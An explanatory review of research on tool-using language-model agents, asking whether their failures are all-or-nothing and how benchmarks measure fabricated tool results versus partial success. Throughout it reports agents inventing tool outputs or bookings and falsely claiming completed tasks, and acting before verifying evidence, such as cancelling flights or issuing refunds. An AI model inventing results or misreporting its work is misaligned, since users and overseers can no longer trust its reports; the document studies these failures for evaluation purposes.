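# Do tool-using language-model agents fail all or nothing? Invented tool results, partial success and how each is measured

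## What a tool call is and what "all or nothing" can mean

A large language model produces text, so it needs other software to read a patient's record, run a program or put an appointment in a calendar. A language-model agent combines a model, a set of tools and a program, which engineers often call the harness, that carries text between them. When a task needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. The harness reads the request, runs the tool and returns the output, known as the observation, to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer for the user. A trace is a full log of the run, with the model's text, its calls, the observations and the final answer.

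Agents built this way sometimes report results that no tool returned. According to one view of agent failure, either the agent runs the tool correctly or the model invents the result, with little partial success in between. This view is harder to test than it looks because it combines a claim about how much work agents do with a claim about how truthfully they describe it.

### The loop on one example

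Suppose a clinic receptionist asks an agent to look up patient P-1043, check whether ibuprofen interacts with anything the patient takes, and book an appointment with Dr Lin on 12 November. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested agents on simulated medical tools that fit this request, named `get_patient_record`, `check_drug_interaction` and `schedule_appointment`. The patient and the values below are only illustrative. A successful run has four rounds.

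1. The model writes a call to `get_patient_record` with the argument P-1043. The harness runs the database query, and the observation is a record listing one drug, the blood thinner warfarin.
2. The model writes a call to `check_drug_interaction` with the arguments warfarin and ibuprofen. It could not have written this call earlier, since the name of the first drug came from the record. The harness runs the check, and the observation is a severe interaction with a raised risk of bleeding.
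3. The model writes a call to `schedule_appointment` with the patient, the doctor and the date. The harness changes the calendar, and the observation is a confirmation number.
4. The model writes ordinary text with no call in it. The harness takes this as the end of the run and shows the text to the receptionist, who reads that the two drugs interact and that the appointment is booked.

The model only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own". In many products the receptionist would see only the text of round 4, and a sentence about a booking reads the same whether or not round 3 took place. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to check the trace or the calendar.

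The calls also differ in the harm a false report causes. The first two only read data, so an invented result gives the receptionist a wrong fact. The booking changes something in the world, so if it is invented, a patient turns up for an appointment that does not exist.

### Text loops and native function calling

A harness has to find the tool call in the model's output, and there are two common ways of arranging this.

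The older way keeps everything in one stream of text. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern. The model alternates between a thought, which is free text with no outside effect, and an action, after which the harness inserts an observation. For question answering, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within that page, or finish with an answer, which ended the run. It picked up the format from a few trajectories written by people, including six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages.

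One appeal of tools was that they would reduce invention. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 50 failed HotpotQA runs from each of two methods, both using Google's 2022 model PaLM-540B. When the model reasoned without tools, hallucinated reasoning or facts accounted for 56% of the failures. With ReAct, which used tools, the figure was 0%. The largest category of ReAct failures was faulty reasoning (47%), which included loops where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. This evidence is old and comes from a small sample on one kind of task, but it shows that a text loop doesn't necessarily fill up with invented results.

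Later software turned the pattern into a template of labelled lines. LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, documents one version in *create_react_agent*. The model writes a "Thought" line, an "Action" line with the tool's name and an "Action Input" line with its arguments. An "Observation" line follows, and the run ends with a "Final Answer". For the clinic request, the first action line would contain `get_patient_record` and the input line P-1043, and the harness would extract both by pattern matching.

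The observation is part of the same text that the model is continuing, so the model can invent one. After an action input, the template makes an observation the obvious next line, and the model can write it as fluently as any other. LangChain's agent therefore stops generation by default as soon as "Observation:" appears, which LangChain documents as a way to avoid hallucination. Its parser also raises an error when a single output contains both an action and a final answer. Gurram's harness had neither safeguard, so a model that wrote an action and a final answer together ended the run before the action was executed. LangChain now describes its own text-loop agent as older and poorly suited to production.

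Native function calling makes the tool call a separate type of output. In Anthropic's version, the model's response ends with a stop reason of "tool_use" and includes a block with an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. The developer's code runs the tool and sends back a result block. This repeats for as long as the model's responses end with that stop reason. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange as a function call and a function call output, linked by a shared identifier. The model's turn ends before the result exists, and the developer's code adds the result separately from the model's output.

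The separate slot also gives failures a place to show up. The harness can mark a result as an error, and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* asks developers to do this even for calls they decided to skip. If a model requested the interaction check and the booking together, and the check crashed, the harness could leave the booking alone and return an error for it with a short explanation. The model would then have an explicit record of which steps ran. (Tools can also fail without any such mark, by returning a success status with nothing usable inside.)

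Native function calling prevents one kind of invented result, but a model can still claim a result without calling a tool. OpenAI tells developers that a response may contain zero, one or several calls, and this kind of loop treats a response with no calls as the final answer. If a model immediately replies that P-1043 has her appointment, without calling anything, a native interface accepts the reply just as a text loop would.

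### Work done and report given

For any run, we can ask whether the agent carried out none, some or all of the required steps correctly, and separately whether its final answer matches the trace. The answers combine into six cases, and the clinic request can end in any of them.

| Steps carried out | The report is accurate | The report is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The record system is down. The agent says so, and says that it has checked and booked nothing. | The agent makes no calls. It reports a drug list, an interaction result and a booking. |
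| Some | The agent reads the record and checks the drugs, but the calendar rejects the booking. It reports the interaction and says that there is no appointment. | The agent reads the record and checks the drugs, and never calls the booking tool. It reports the interaction and says that the appointment is booked. |
| All | The agent completes the three steps and reports them as they happened. | The agent completes the three steps but tells the receptionist that the drugs do not interact. |

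The middle row of the grid is partial success. An honest failure report is an answer that accurately states what the agent could not do or obtain, and it can come from the top or middle row. A false success is a claim that the task is done when it is not, however much of the work the agent did. Fabricated execution is narrower, because it means reporting a tool's result or an action when no call was run. It covers all three statements in the top right cell but only the booking in the cell below. If the booking call had run but returned nothing usable, announcing an appointment anyway would be fabrication after failure.

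The run in the middle right cell doesn't fit the binary view. The agent did two of the three steps properly but claimed all three, so the run is a partial success with an invention in its report. Sorting runs into either "partly worked" or "made it up" discards one of those facts, and the sorting rule determines which. Gurram's validator, a program that checks each trace against the correct calls, arguments, resulting state and reported values, gives every run the first outcome code that fits. It tests for "fabricated", which includes claiming a change that never succeeded, before "incomplete". This rule would code the clinic run with the imaginary booking as fabricated, without recording its two correct steps. That is a sensible way to count fabrications, but it can't also count partly finished runs.

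A tool call can run without error and still not be "carried out correctly". If the agent requests patient P-1034 instead of P-1043, it gets a valid record for the wrong patient. It may then report every observation faithfully, inventing nothing, and still have done none of the work the receptionist wanted. The grid counts such a step as not done. The number of completed steps also doesn't measure their value. An agent that books the appointment and skips the interaction check completes as many steps as one that does the check and skips the booking, but the clinic would prefer one outcome to the other.

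### Three claims in place of one

With work and report apart, the all-or-nothing view splits into three claims that evidence can bear on separately.

**(a) Few failed runs are partly complete.** P(some steps done | task failed) is the share of failed runs in which the agent carried out at least one required step correctly, but not all of them. The binary view holds only if this share is low.

**(b) Most failed runs contain fabricated execution.** P(fabricated execution | task failed) is the share of failed runs in which the agent reported at least one result or action for which it made no tool call. The binary view holds only if this share is high.

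**(c) Once a tool fails, the agent either admits it or invents a result, with nothing in between.** This claim starts from a different event, the failure of a tool. A run can still succeed after a tool fails, for instance if a second attempt works, and a task can fail even though every tool worked.

The shares in (a) and (b) do not have to add up to one, because a single run can count towards both. If ten failed clinic runs are all of the kind in the middle right cell, every run includes both invention and partial completion. Both shares are then 100%, so (b) holds and (a) is false. If the record system was down in all ten runs and the agent said so, both shares are zero. Those failures are entirely all-or-nothing, yet they involve no invention. A high rate of invention is therefore no evidence that partial success is rare.

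The condition "task failed" changes the denominator. Studies usually report fabrication as a share of all runs, which makes it look small for capable models because they fail less. Gurram's validator passed DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, on 69.3% of the baseline tasks it could check and coded 8.2% of the runs as fabricated. Every run with that code is a failure, so fabricated runs make up 8.2 of the 30.7 percentage points that failed, or about 27% of failures. This figure only approximates (b), because the code also covers runs where the model made a booking call, the call failed, and the model reported success.

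A task that needs only one call cannot show partial completion, because a single step is either done or not done, so one-call tests bear only on (b) and (c). Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Each of their 1,024 items requires one value, such as an account balance, from one declared tool that always returns something unusable. They also force the model to make the call, which rules out fabricated execution, so their test bears only on (c).

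Their labels include two outcomes between an honest report and a fabrication. If the tool returns a garbled string instead of the balance, a model that reports honestly withholds the balance and says the value was unreadable, while a model that fabricates states a balance or presents the garbled string as one. In a hedged answer, the model gives a value but warns that it may be corrupt. In an unfaithful refusal, it withholds the value but invents a reason, such as a lack of permission to view accounts. Both were rare. Sethi and colleagues found one hedged answer in 5,111 responses, and unfaithful refusals made up at most 1.74% of responses on the items where the tool's declared purpose covered the request.

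That is good support for (c) when a task asks for a single value, with some reservations. A language model assigned the labels, which were checked against the judgement of one human annotator on only 30 items. All the models tested date from 2025, and Gurram's set also includes none released in 2026. A one-value task also leaves little room for a report that is partly honest and partly invented. In the clinic, an agent could admit that the booking failed and, in the same answer, make up the result of the interaction check. Testing whether agents do this requires tasks with several steps.

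The report considers three positions: that agents do fail in this binary way, that their failures are of many kinds and often partial, and that failures look binary because of the harness and all-or-nothing scoring. All-or-nothing scoring gives a task 1 if the agent meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a clinic run that stops after two good steps scores 0, the same as one that never starts.

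## The case that agents either run the tool or invent the result

Nobody seems to have defended the binary view in print, but several observations suggest it, and developers can run into them early. In an undated post on Google's AI developer forum, *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, a user described an application that let Gemini 1.5, a model family from 2024, run commands on a Windows computer. When the user asked for the calculator, the log recorded the command and the calculator opened. On more complex commands, by the user's account, the model wrote as though it had sent the call, but no call went out. One person's bug report is weak evidence about causes, but a developer who sees the same tool either work perfectly or never start will naturally suspect that there are only two outcomes.

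Other projects have logged similar bugs. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on issue reports from software projects, cites one in which the model ran past the "Observation:" stop marker and wrote the tool's response itself. In another, the model claimed to have data without calling the tool that held it. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucinations" for a wider set of errors in which an agent wrongly assumes that a tool ran successfully, and attributes many of them to poor tool documentation. These errors also include cases where the agent calls an outdated or invalid tool and continues as if the call had worked.

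These sources show that invented execution happens. The binary view is the stronger claim that agents rarely fail in any other way. The best argument for it starts from a simple model of how errors arise.

### How one early decision could produce the pattern

One would normally expect tasks with several steps to fail partway. If each of the three calls in the clinic request succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of runs, and all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The agent gets one or two calls right in the remaining 27.0%. Nearly every failure is then partial, so the binary view is wrong.

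Suppose instead that the model either uses tools from the start of a run or never uses them. It skips them in 30% of runs, and in the other 70% each call succeeds 98% of the time. About 65.9% of runs then succeed, 30.0% achieve nothing and 4.1% are partly complete. Partial runs now make up about 12% of failures.

The general formula is short. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model skips its tools, *p* the chance that a call succeeds once the model has started, and *n* the number of calls the task needs. Then

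P(partial | failed) = (1 − s)(1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (1 − (1 − s)pⁿ)

The numerator is the chance that the model starts and gets some but not all of the calls right, and the denominator is the chance that the run fails for any reason. A few illustrative values show how much the result depends on the inputs.

| Runs that skip tools | Success per call | Calls needed | Runs that succeed | Runs that achieve nothing | Runs partly complete | Partial share of failures |
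|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27.0% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 98% | 3 | 65.9% | 30.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| 30% | 98% | 10 | 57.2% | 30.0% | 12.8% | 30% |
| 5% | 98% | 3 | 89.4% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 53% |

So a binary pattern needs a common cause, an early event that determines the outcome of every step. That event must also be frequent compared with ordinary errors. If a model skips its tools in only 5% of runs, about half of its failures are partial even though it handles each call very well. Longer tasks also weaken the pattern, since each extra call is another chance for an error after earlier calls have succeeded.

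The calculation assumes that calls are independent, but in practice they often aren't. The clinic agent, for example, cannot check a drug interaction before it has read the patient's record. Suppose that each call succeeds 90% of the time and that any failed call ends the run. Then 10% of runs fail at the first call and complete nothing, while another 17.1% stop after one or two good steps. The share of failures that are partial drops from 99.6% to 63%. More than a third of the failures achieve nothing, even though this calculation includes no decision to skip a tool. Many runs with no completed steps therefore don't prove that the model decided early on not to use its tools. The cause could equally be a hard first step or a record system that was down.

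The arithmetic also doesn't show whether agents are honest, since an agent that skips its tools might admit it. The binary view holds only if models often skip their tools entirely and then report results anyway.

### Runs in which the agent never calls a tool

There is decent evidence that agents sometimes skip tool calls altogether, and that small changes can trigger this. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested agents on WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, varying only how the user phrased the request. When requests were phrased formally, the share of tasks with no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, and accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points. That 11.8-point rise is close to the fall in accuracy, as we would expect if most of the additional failures were runs in which the agent called no tool.

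With indirect wording, the share of tasks with no call rose only to 1.5%, a change small enough to be chance, but the agent's calls matched the required ones less well. The F1 score for this match, which falls when an agent leaves out required calls or makes unneeded ones, dropped by 8.42 points. In these runs the agent acted but left things in the wrong state. The early-decision account fits most of the failures caused by formal wording but not most of those caused by indirect wording, so it can be right about one cause of failure and wrong about another within a single experiment, even when the tools and tasks are the same.

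The pattern also varies widely between models. *EmailBench* (2026) tests agents on workplace email and productivity tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI models from 2025, each failed 71 scenarios (34.5% of the total) without making a tool call. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, had seven such failures, and the larger Opus model had four. Sonnet 4.5 failed another 130 scenarios after making at least one call, which is about 95% of its failures.

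Even GPT-5 fits the binary picture only in part. Its failed runs averaged 1.52 calls each, including the 71 runs that made none. Since the benchmark has 206 scenarios, the failed runs that did use tools must have averaged at least 2.3 calls, and more if GPT-5 failed fewer than all 206. That is hard to reconcile with a model that either completes the task or never starts it. However, some of those calls may have been useless, and a count of calls doesn't separate good ones from bad.

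Neither set of counts shows whether the agents invented anything, because a run with no tool call can end in a made-up result, a refusal or a question to the user. Evidence on invention has to come from studies that compare final answers with traces.

### How often agents invent results without calling a tool

The most direct count comes from Gurram, who ran 13 models in the same text loop. Nine were proprietary, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The other four were small open-weight models, three from the Qwen2.5 family plus Hermes-3. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier. The tasks covered weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, with three tools in each area, as well as general-knowledge questions.

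The tools are Python simulators. Most compute their output from the arguments of the call, so a query for the same city and date always returns the same weather. A researcher can therefore check for an invented result by running the call the agent should have made and comparing the output with what the agent reported. The calendar is an exception, since several sessions share and change it. To test the method, Gurram replayed 10,396 logged observations from the other tools, and the simulators reproduced all of them.

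A rule-based classifier then flags a run if the harness executed no tool call but the final answer reports results that should have come from a tool. Gurram applied it to 200 runs for most models and 50 for the rest. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models.

These rates are probably too low, because the classifier catches only an estimated 66% to 73% of real fabrications (its recall). If all its flags are correct, the true rate for the worst model would be between 58% and 64%. The recall estimate is provisional because Gurram has not yet checked it against human labels.

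The worst model's results support the binary view. Every flagged run is a failure, so invented results account for at least 42.5% of that model's failures, and possibly much more. At the other end of the range, a model with no detected invented results provides no support for the view. A claim about how "agents" fail has to average over these differences, and the average would depend mostly on which models the researcher picked.

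Across the 13 models, the fabrication rate correlates at 0.88 with the share of runs that had no call, as the early-decision account predicts. Part of this correlation is built in, because a run counts as fabricated only if it has no executed call, so no model can fabricate more often than it skips the tool. The correlation is still informative, because it would have been weaker if the models that skip most had usually admitted that they had no data.

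Some evidence suggests that agents can skip a tool without inventing its result. In one condition, Gurram replaced an argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester in place of London, to see whether the error would reach the final answer. According to the third version of the paper, Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely executed a tool, so there was seldom a call to corrupt. An early version had instead credited the model with rejecting 95% of the corrupted arguments. No model's fabrication rate comes near 95%, even after a generous correction for recall, so if Gemini-2.0-Flash skipped its tools that often, a fair number of those runs must have ended without an invented result.

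It also isn't clear whether the model or the harness made the early decision. According to Gurram, most of these fabrications trace back to the harness's parser rule, which could end a run before the software executed a call the model had written. This matters a lot for explaining the pattern, but the user receives an invented result either way.

Runs of this kind are also easy to mistake for successes. Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's runs as correct or incorrect, using only short task descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without the correct values. On the 85 runs that the validator could check, it disagreed with the majority of annotators 18 times. In eight of those cases, the agent had executed no tool and described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted. A wholly invented answer has no visible break between real and invented parts. This may be one reason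 the binary view feels natural to people who later open the trace and find that no tool result supports an answer they took for a full success.

### Whether real tools change the result

Models might behave differently with simulated tools than with real ones. To test this, Gurram had four OpenAI models attempt each of 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, giving 320 pairs of runs. This pilot replaces a 37-task pilot that Gurram has withdrawn.

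The models fabricated results in 13.8% of the runs with simulated tools (44 of 320) and 11.6% of the runs with real ones (37 of 320). In 33 pairs of runs, the model invented a result with one kind of tool but not the other. These counts imply that the model invented a result only with simulated tools in 20 pairs, only with real tools in 13, and with both in 24.

If the kind of tool made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 13 would turn up about 30% of the time. The pilot therefore gives no good reason to think real tools reduce invention, but it is too small to show that the rates are equal. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 points in favour of the simulated tools to 5.7 points in favour of the real ones. The pilot also used different tasks from the main study, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the range of 0% to 42.5%.

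In 23 of the 33 pairs with different outcomes, the model called a tool in one run but not in the other. It tended to invent the result only in the run without a call. This is the best evidence for the early-decision account, because it compares a model with itself on the same task. In the other ten pairs, the model presumably skipped the tool both times and stated a result in only one run.

Even here, a run that avoids fabrication has not necessarily succeeded. It may have called a tool and got the right answer, queried the wrong city, or finished two steps of three. The 23 pairs show that a single choice at the start often decides whether the model invents its whole answer, but not that everything goes well once the model has chosen to use its tools.

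### A case from a newer model and a different harness

Gurram's models are old by now and all ran in the same unusual loop, but wholesale invention has also appeared in a newer model in an established agent harness. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in four such harnesses, including several models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025, made no tool calls but returned a complete answer, including a submission ID that only the system accepting the submission could have issued. The model was running in Google's own agent development kit, so the parser rule in Gurram's harness cannot explain the invented answer.

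One run is enough to prove that the failure exists outside Gurram's loop, but not to estimate how common it is. The benchmark's main scores don't help much with that either, because Liu and colleagues built it to measure whether agents refrain from acting when they should. Each of its 263 items is a pair of tasks in the same simulated environment. The agent should go ahead with one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, where the researchers have changed a single detail, for example by removing a required parameter or planting a contradiction. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models stayed below 50%.

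A program checks whether the agent made the calls that change something, such as sending an email, and another language model, GPT-5.4, classifies the final answer as acting or abstaining. For tasks that should change something, the two checks must agree, so an agent that announces a submission without making one fails. Tasks that only ask for information involve no such calls, so they are scored on GPT-5.4's classification alone. An agent that invented its report without reading anything could therefore pass. Neither a low nor a high score on this benchmark shows how often an agent invents results.

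Liu and colleagues also describe a pattern that doesn't fit the binary view, which they call post-hoc abstention. Asked to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat existed and told the user so. They had really cancelled the flight and reported the result truthfully, but the traveller was left without a flight. This is arguably worse than an invented booking that somebody notices in time, and it happened because the agent carried out half of the request correctly. Liu and colleagues treat it as a recurring failure among current models.

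### Partial runs are missing from the counts

The evidence so far makes a reasonable case that some models, in some settings, have a distinct failure mode in which they run no tool and invent the whole answer. It doesn't show how often failures are partial, and much of it could not have shown this.

Gurram's classifier is the clearest example. It flags a run only if the agent executed no calls, so it ignores the clinic run, where the agent made two real calls and invented a booking. Because of this rule, invention and partial work never occur together in the flagged runs, however the agents behave.

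Counts of runs without a call have a similar gap. They identify the runs where the agent did nothing but lump together all the others. Sonnet 4.5's 130 failures with calls in *EmailBench* could all be near misses with one step left undone, which would refute the binary view for that model. They could also all be runs where every call was wrong. That would be consistent with claim (a), but the binary view doesn't describe agents that fail completely while using their tools.

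A proper test would count how many steps the agent carried out correctly in each failed run of a multi-step task, and would separately record any tool results it invented.

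## The case that most failures are partial or of other kinds

If agents fail in many ways, and often partway through a task, invented results should account for a minority of failures, and failed runs should often contain steps the agent carried out correctly. Gurram's validator gives the clearest figures on invented results because it assigns a code to every failed run. Newer benchmarks that track how far each run got give better evidence on completed steps.

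### Invention as a share of failures

The validator compares each failed run with seven codes in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits.

1. **Fabricated.** The answer states values or a completed change although no call ran, or it claims a change that never succeeded.
2. **Schema error.** Every call was malformed, and the answer asserts nothing.
3. **Refused.** The agent declined the task.
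4. **Incomplete.** At least one required call is missing.
5. **Wrong parameters.** The agent called the right tools but with a wrong argument, such as another patient's number.
6. **Wrong state.** The changes the agent made differ from the ones it should have made.
7. **Wrong answer values.** The calls were right, but the answer leaves out or misstates what they returned.

"Incomplete" also covers runs in which the agent called no tools and claimed nothing, so it doesn't measure partial success alone. A better sign of progress is whether the agent called every tool the task required, which the validator checks separately. The table gives both measures as shares of each model's failures, calculated from Gurram's published rates. Those rates cover 306 checkable tasks for each model except o3-mini, which has 35.

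| Model | Runs that failed | Failures coded as fabricated | Failures in which the agent called every required tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.4% | 54% | under 1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 38% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.7% | 27% | 28% |
| o3-mini | 22.9% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.9% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 18% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 43.5% | 0% | 20% |

Fabrication accounts for most failures in only one of the seven models. It accounts for about 30% of failures across all seven, and about 20% when Gemini-2.0-Flash is excluded. GPT-4.1-nano is the clearest counterexample to claim (b), since it failed more than 40% of its tasks and none of its runs were coded as fabricated. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have largely replaced that generation of agents.

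The code includes failed bookings that the agent reported as successes, but it also misses some inventions. Suppose the clinic agent reads the patient's record, skips the interaction check and makes up the check's result. The run is coded "incomplete" because a call did run and the agent invented a fact rather than a change. Gurram doesn't report how often this happened. Invention would account for half of GPT-4.1-mini's failures if about one in five of its failures with other codes included an invention of this kind. For DeepSeek-V3, it would take about one in three. Shares that high are conceivable, so the table makes (b) look unlikely for most of these models but doesn't rule it out.

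If the binary view is right, agents should invent a result in almost every run where they call no tool. Gurram had 734 such runs from the wrong-argument experiment, and a language model acting as judge found an invented result in 437 of them, or 60%. The remaining answers included refusals, statements of intent and unfilled placeholders. The share differed sharply between models, at 28 of 30 for GPT-4.1-mini and 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini. If these provisional labels are roughly right, agents that call no tool invent a result more often than not, but far from always.

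### Real calls that lead to wrong answers

The wrong-argument experiment also shows a kind of failure that involves neither a skipped tool nor an invented result. Gurram ran each task twice with the same model, once with the planted error in the first call and once without it. The harness swapped the argument after the model had written its call, so the agent couldn't refuse the bad argument, but it could notice that the result was for the wrong city or patient and make the call again.

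Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the swap to 74.5% with it. In 286 pairs, the answer was right without the swap and wrong with it. The reverse happened in 47 pairs, presumably because of ordinary variation between runs. In the 376 pairs where the corrupted run made at least one call and all its calls were valid, the error rate rose more, from 26.3% to 71.0%.

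Of the 286 answers that turned wrong, 27 (about 9%) were fabricated. Another 157 received the "wrong parameters" code, because the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. A further 48 runs were incomplete, 39 ended in a refusal, and the other 15 misstated values or contained only malformed calls.

In 152 of the 157 runs with a wrong parameter, the agent had supplied correct arguments, so the error was the one Gurram planted. In 135, the answer also contained values that the correct observation didn't support. This would happen, for example, if an agent asked about London reported Manchester's weather. The answer would be wrong throughout, even though the agent had called a real tool and may have copied its output exactly.

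Gurram chose the error, so these proportions don't measure how often agents fail this way on their own. Not every such run is a partial success, either. If the task needed only one call, and that call went to the wrong city, the agent completed nothing. The experiment supports the claim that there are other kinds of failure, but it gives little evidence about how much of the task agents complete in failed runs.

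### Skipped tools and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The models range from Llama-3.1, released in 2024, to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.4-Mini. For 750 of the questions, the model needs a tool, which returns a value chosen to differ from one the model might remember. An answer with the remembered value therefore shows that the model didn't follow the tool. The other 250 questions need no tool, although the model has the same tools available.

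A rule-based classifier and two language models label each trace, and the majority decides. If all three disagree, as they did in 1.5% of cases, the rule-based label stands. The two language models outvoted the classifier in another 8.4%, often because it missed a faithful paraphrase of the tool's value. The averages in this table are again unweighted arithmetic means across models.

| Label | What happened | Mean share of relevant questions | Range across models |
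|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | The model needed a tool but made no valid call | 19.3% | 11.8% to 28.5% |
| Result-Ignore | The model called the tool but didn't use what it returned | 4.8% | 0.7% to 30.4% |
| Output-Fabrication | The model called the tool and added invented details | 0.9% | 0.1% to 2.4% |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | The model called a tool on a question that needed none | 9.5% | 0% to 98.4% |

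The 0.9% counts only inventions in runs where the model had called a tool, so it doesn't prove that invention is rare. The benchmark codes inventions without a call as Tool-Skip, together with answers from memory and honest admissions. For example, GLM-4-9b and Mistral-7b, which Soni left out of the ranking, completed no clean tool calls, but several of their answers named a tool as the source of plausible values. The benchmark codes this fabricated execution as Tool-Skip. Since skips make up about 77% of the failures on questions that need a tool, the data are consistent with either a very low or a very high rate of invention.

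The results favour the binary view in one respect. When a model made a valid call, it used the result cleanly about 93% of the time on average. Most failures came from not calling a tool, as one would expect if an early decision settles the outcome. However, each question needs only one round of tool use, so partial completion has little chance to appear.

Ignored results don't fit the two-way picture. The model runs the right tool and receives the right value, but answers with something else. This was about five times as common as invented detail after a call, though the two Llama-3.1 models contribute almost half of the average rate, which falls to 2.9% without them. Under the stricter rule-based labels, the median rate among the other 17 models was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that a remembered share price or market value may compete with the figure from the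 tool, but the experiment can't confirm what happens inside the model.

Some agents fail by calling tools unnecessarily, which is the opposite of never starting. Almost all of these calls came from Llama-3.1 models. The 8B and 70B models called a tool on 98.4% and 77.7% of the questions that needed none, while every other model did so on less than 2%.

### Acting too early and stopping too soon

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested five models from 2026 on simulated tasks in areas such as customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. The models were the proprietary GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, plus GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. Each ran both in a harness associated with its own family, such as Claude Code for Claude, and in a shared ReAct harness. A deterministic program checked every trace,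 and the reported rates average three runs per case.

The benchmark distinguishes reading from acting. For example, before an agent issues a refund, it has to look up the charge, confirm that the charge is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund. A run fails if the agent issues the refund without establishing these facts, even if the refund is correct. This standard is stricter than most users would apply, and it raises the number of failures.

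On tasks that call for a single action, the common failure was acting too early. In 37% to 67% of the runs where an agent tried to act, depending on the model and harness, it did so before finishing the required investigation. Agents that finished the investigation and then acted succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations. On tasks where the right outcome was to investigate and change nothing, agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs, so they were right to change nothing but didn't know enough to justify it.

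Poor judgement doesn't seem to explain most of these failures. Lin and colleagues gave three combinations of model and harness the same 100 single-action cases, but with all the evidence already collected and a proposed action to assess. The models judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly. When they had to gather the evidence and act themselves, they succeeded on only 28% to 52% of the same cases. All the proposed actions in this comparison were valid, but in a separate check the models also rejected all 24 invalid actions.

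An experiment by Lin and colleagues also bears on claim (c), that an agent either admits a tool failure or invents a result. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases and tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in their own harnesses. The agents still acted in 47% to 53% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had also called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily for that exact record. An agent can therefore take a real action despite missing evidence, without stating a made-up result. A check for invented values would miss this, and a customer could still receive an unverified refund.

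Smaller models also fail in other ways. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied open Qwen models from 2024 and 2025 on simulated customer-service conversations. They sorted failures into policy violations, wrong readings of complex tool output, misinterpretation or hallucination, and incomplete or abandoned work, and found that the most common type differs between models. Because hallucination shares a category with misinterpretation, their scheme can't give a rate for invented results. The categories reflect what they saw as the main problems to fix, and three of the four don't require any invention.

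### How far failed runs get

Testing claim (a) requires tasks with several steps. Lin and colleagues included 132 linear workflows, in which each action may depend on the result of an earlier one, and 132 branching workflows, in which some actions are independent and can be done in any order. They report how often an agent executed at least one action but failed to complete the workflow. Dividing this by each combination's failure rate gives the share of failures that were partial in this sense.

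| Model | Own harness, linear | Own harness, branching | Shared harness, linear | Shared harness, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 49% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 60% | 49% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61% | 59% | 28% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66% | 62% | 65% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 22% | 31% | 17% |

Overall, about 48% of failed workflows contained at least one executed action. An executed action is not necessarily correct, but in the failed runs that Lin and colleagues print, the simulator refused actions with a wrong argument or missing evidence. The count understates partial success in one way, because it ignores lookups. A correct run needs about seven lookups on average in the linear workflows and six in the branching ones. An agent that makes six good lookups and then has its first action refused counts as having achieved nothing.

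In one printed run, Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline task and close the filing. It made 21 lookups and completed the first three actions, passing the correct identifiers from one to the next. The simulator then rejected its attempt to close the filing because the agent had never read the required legal rule. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol applied an approved change to a logging configuration but couldn't create the follow-up check because it entered the change's reference number where the tool required the service's name.

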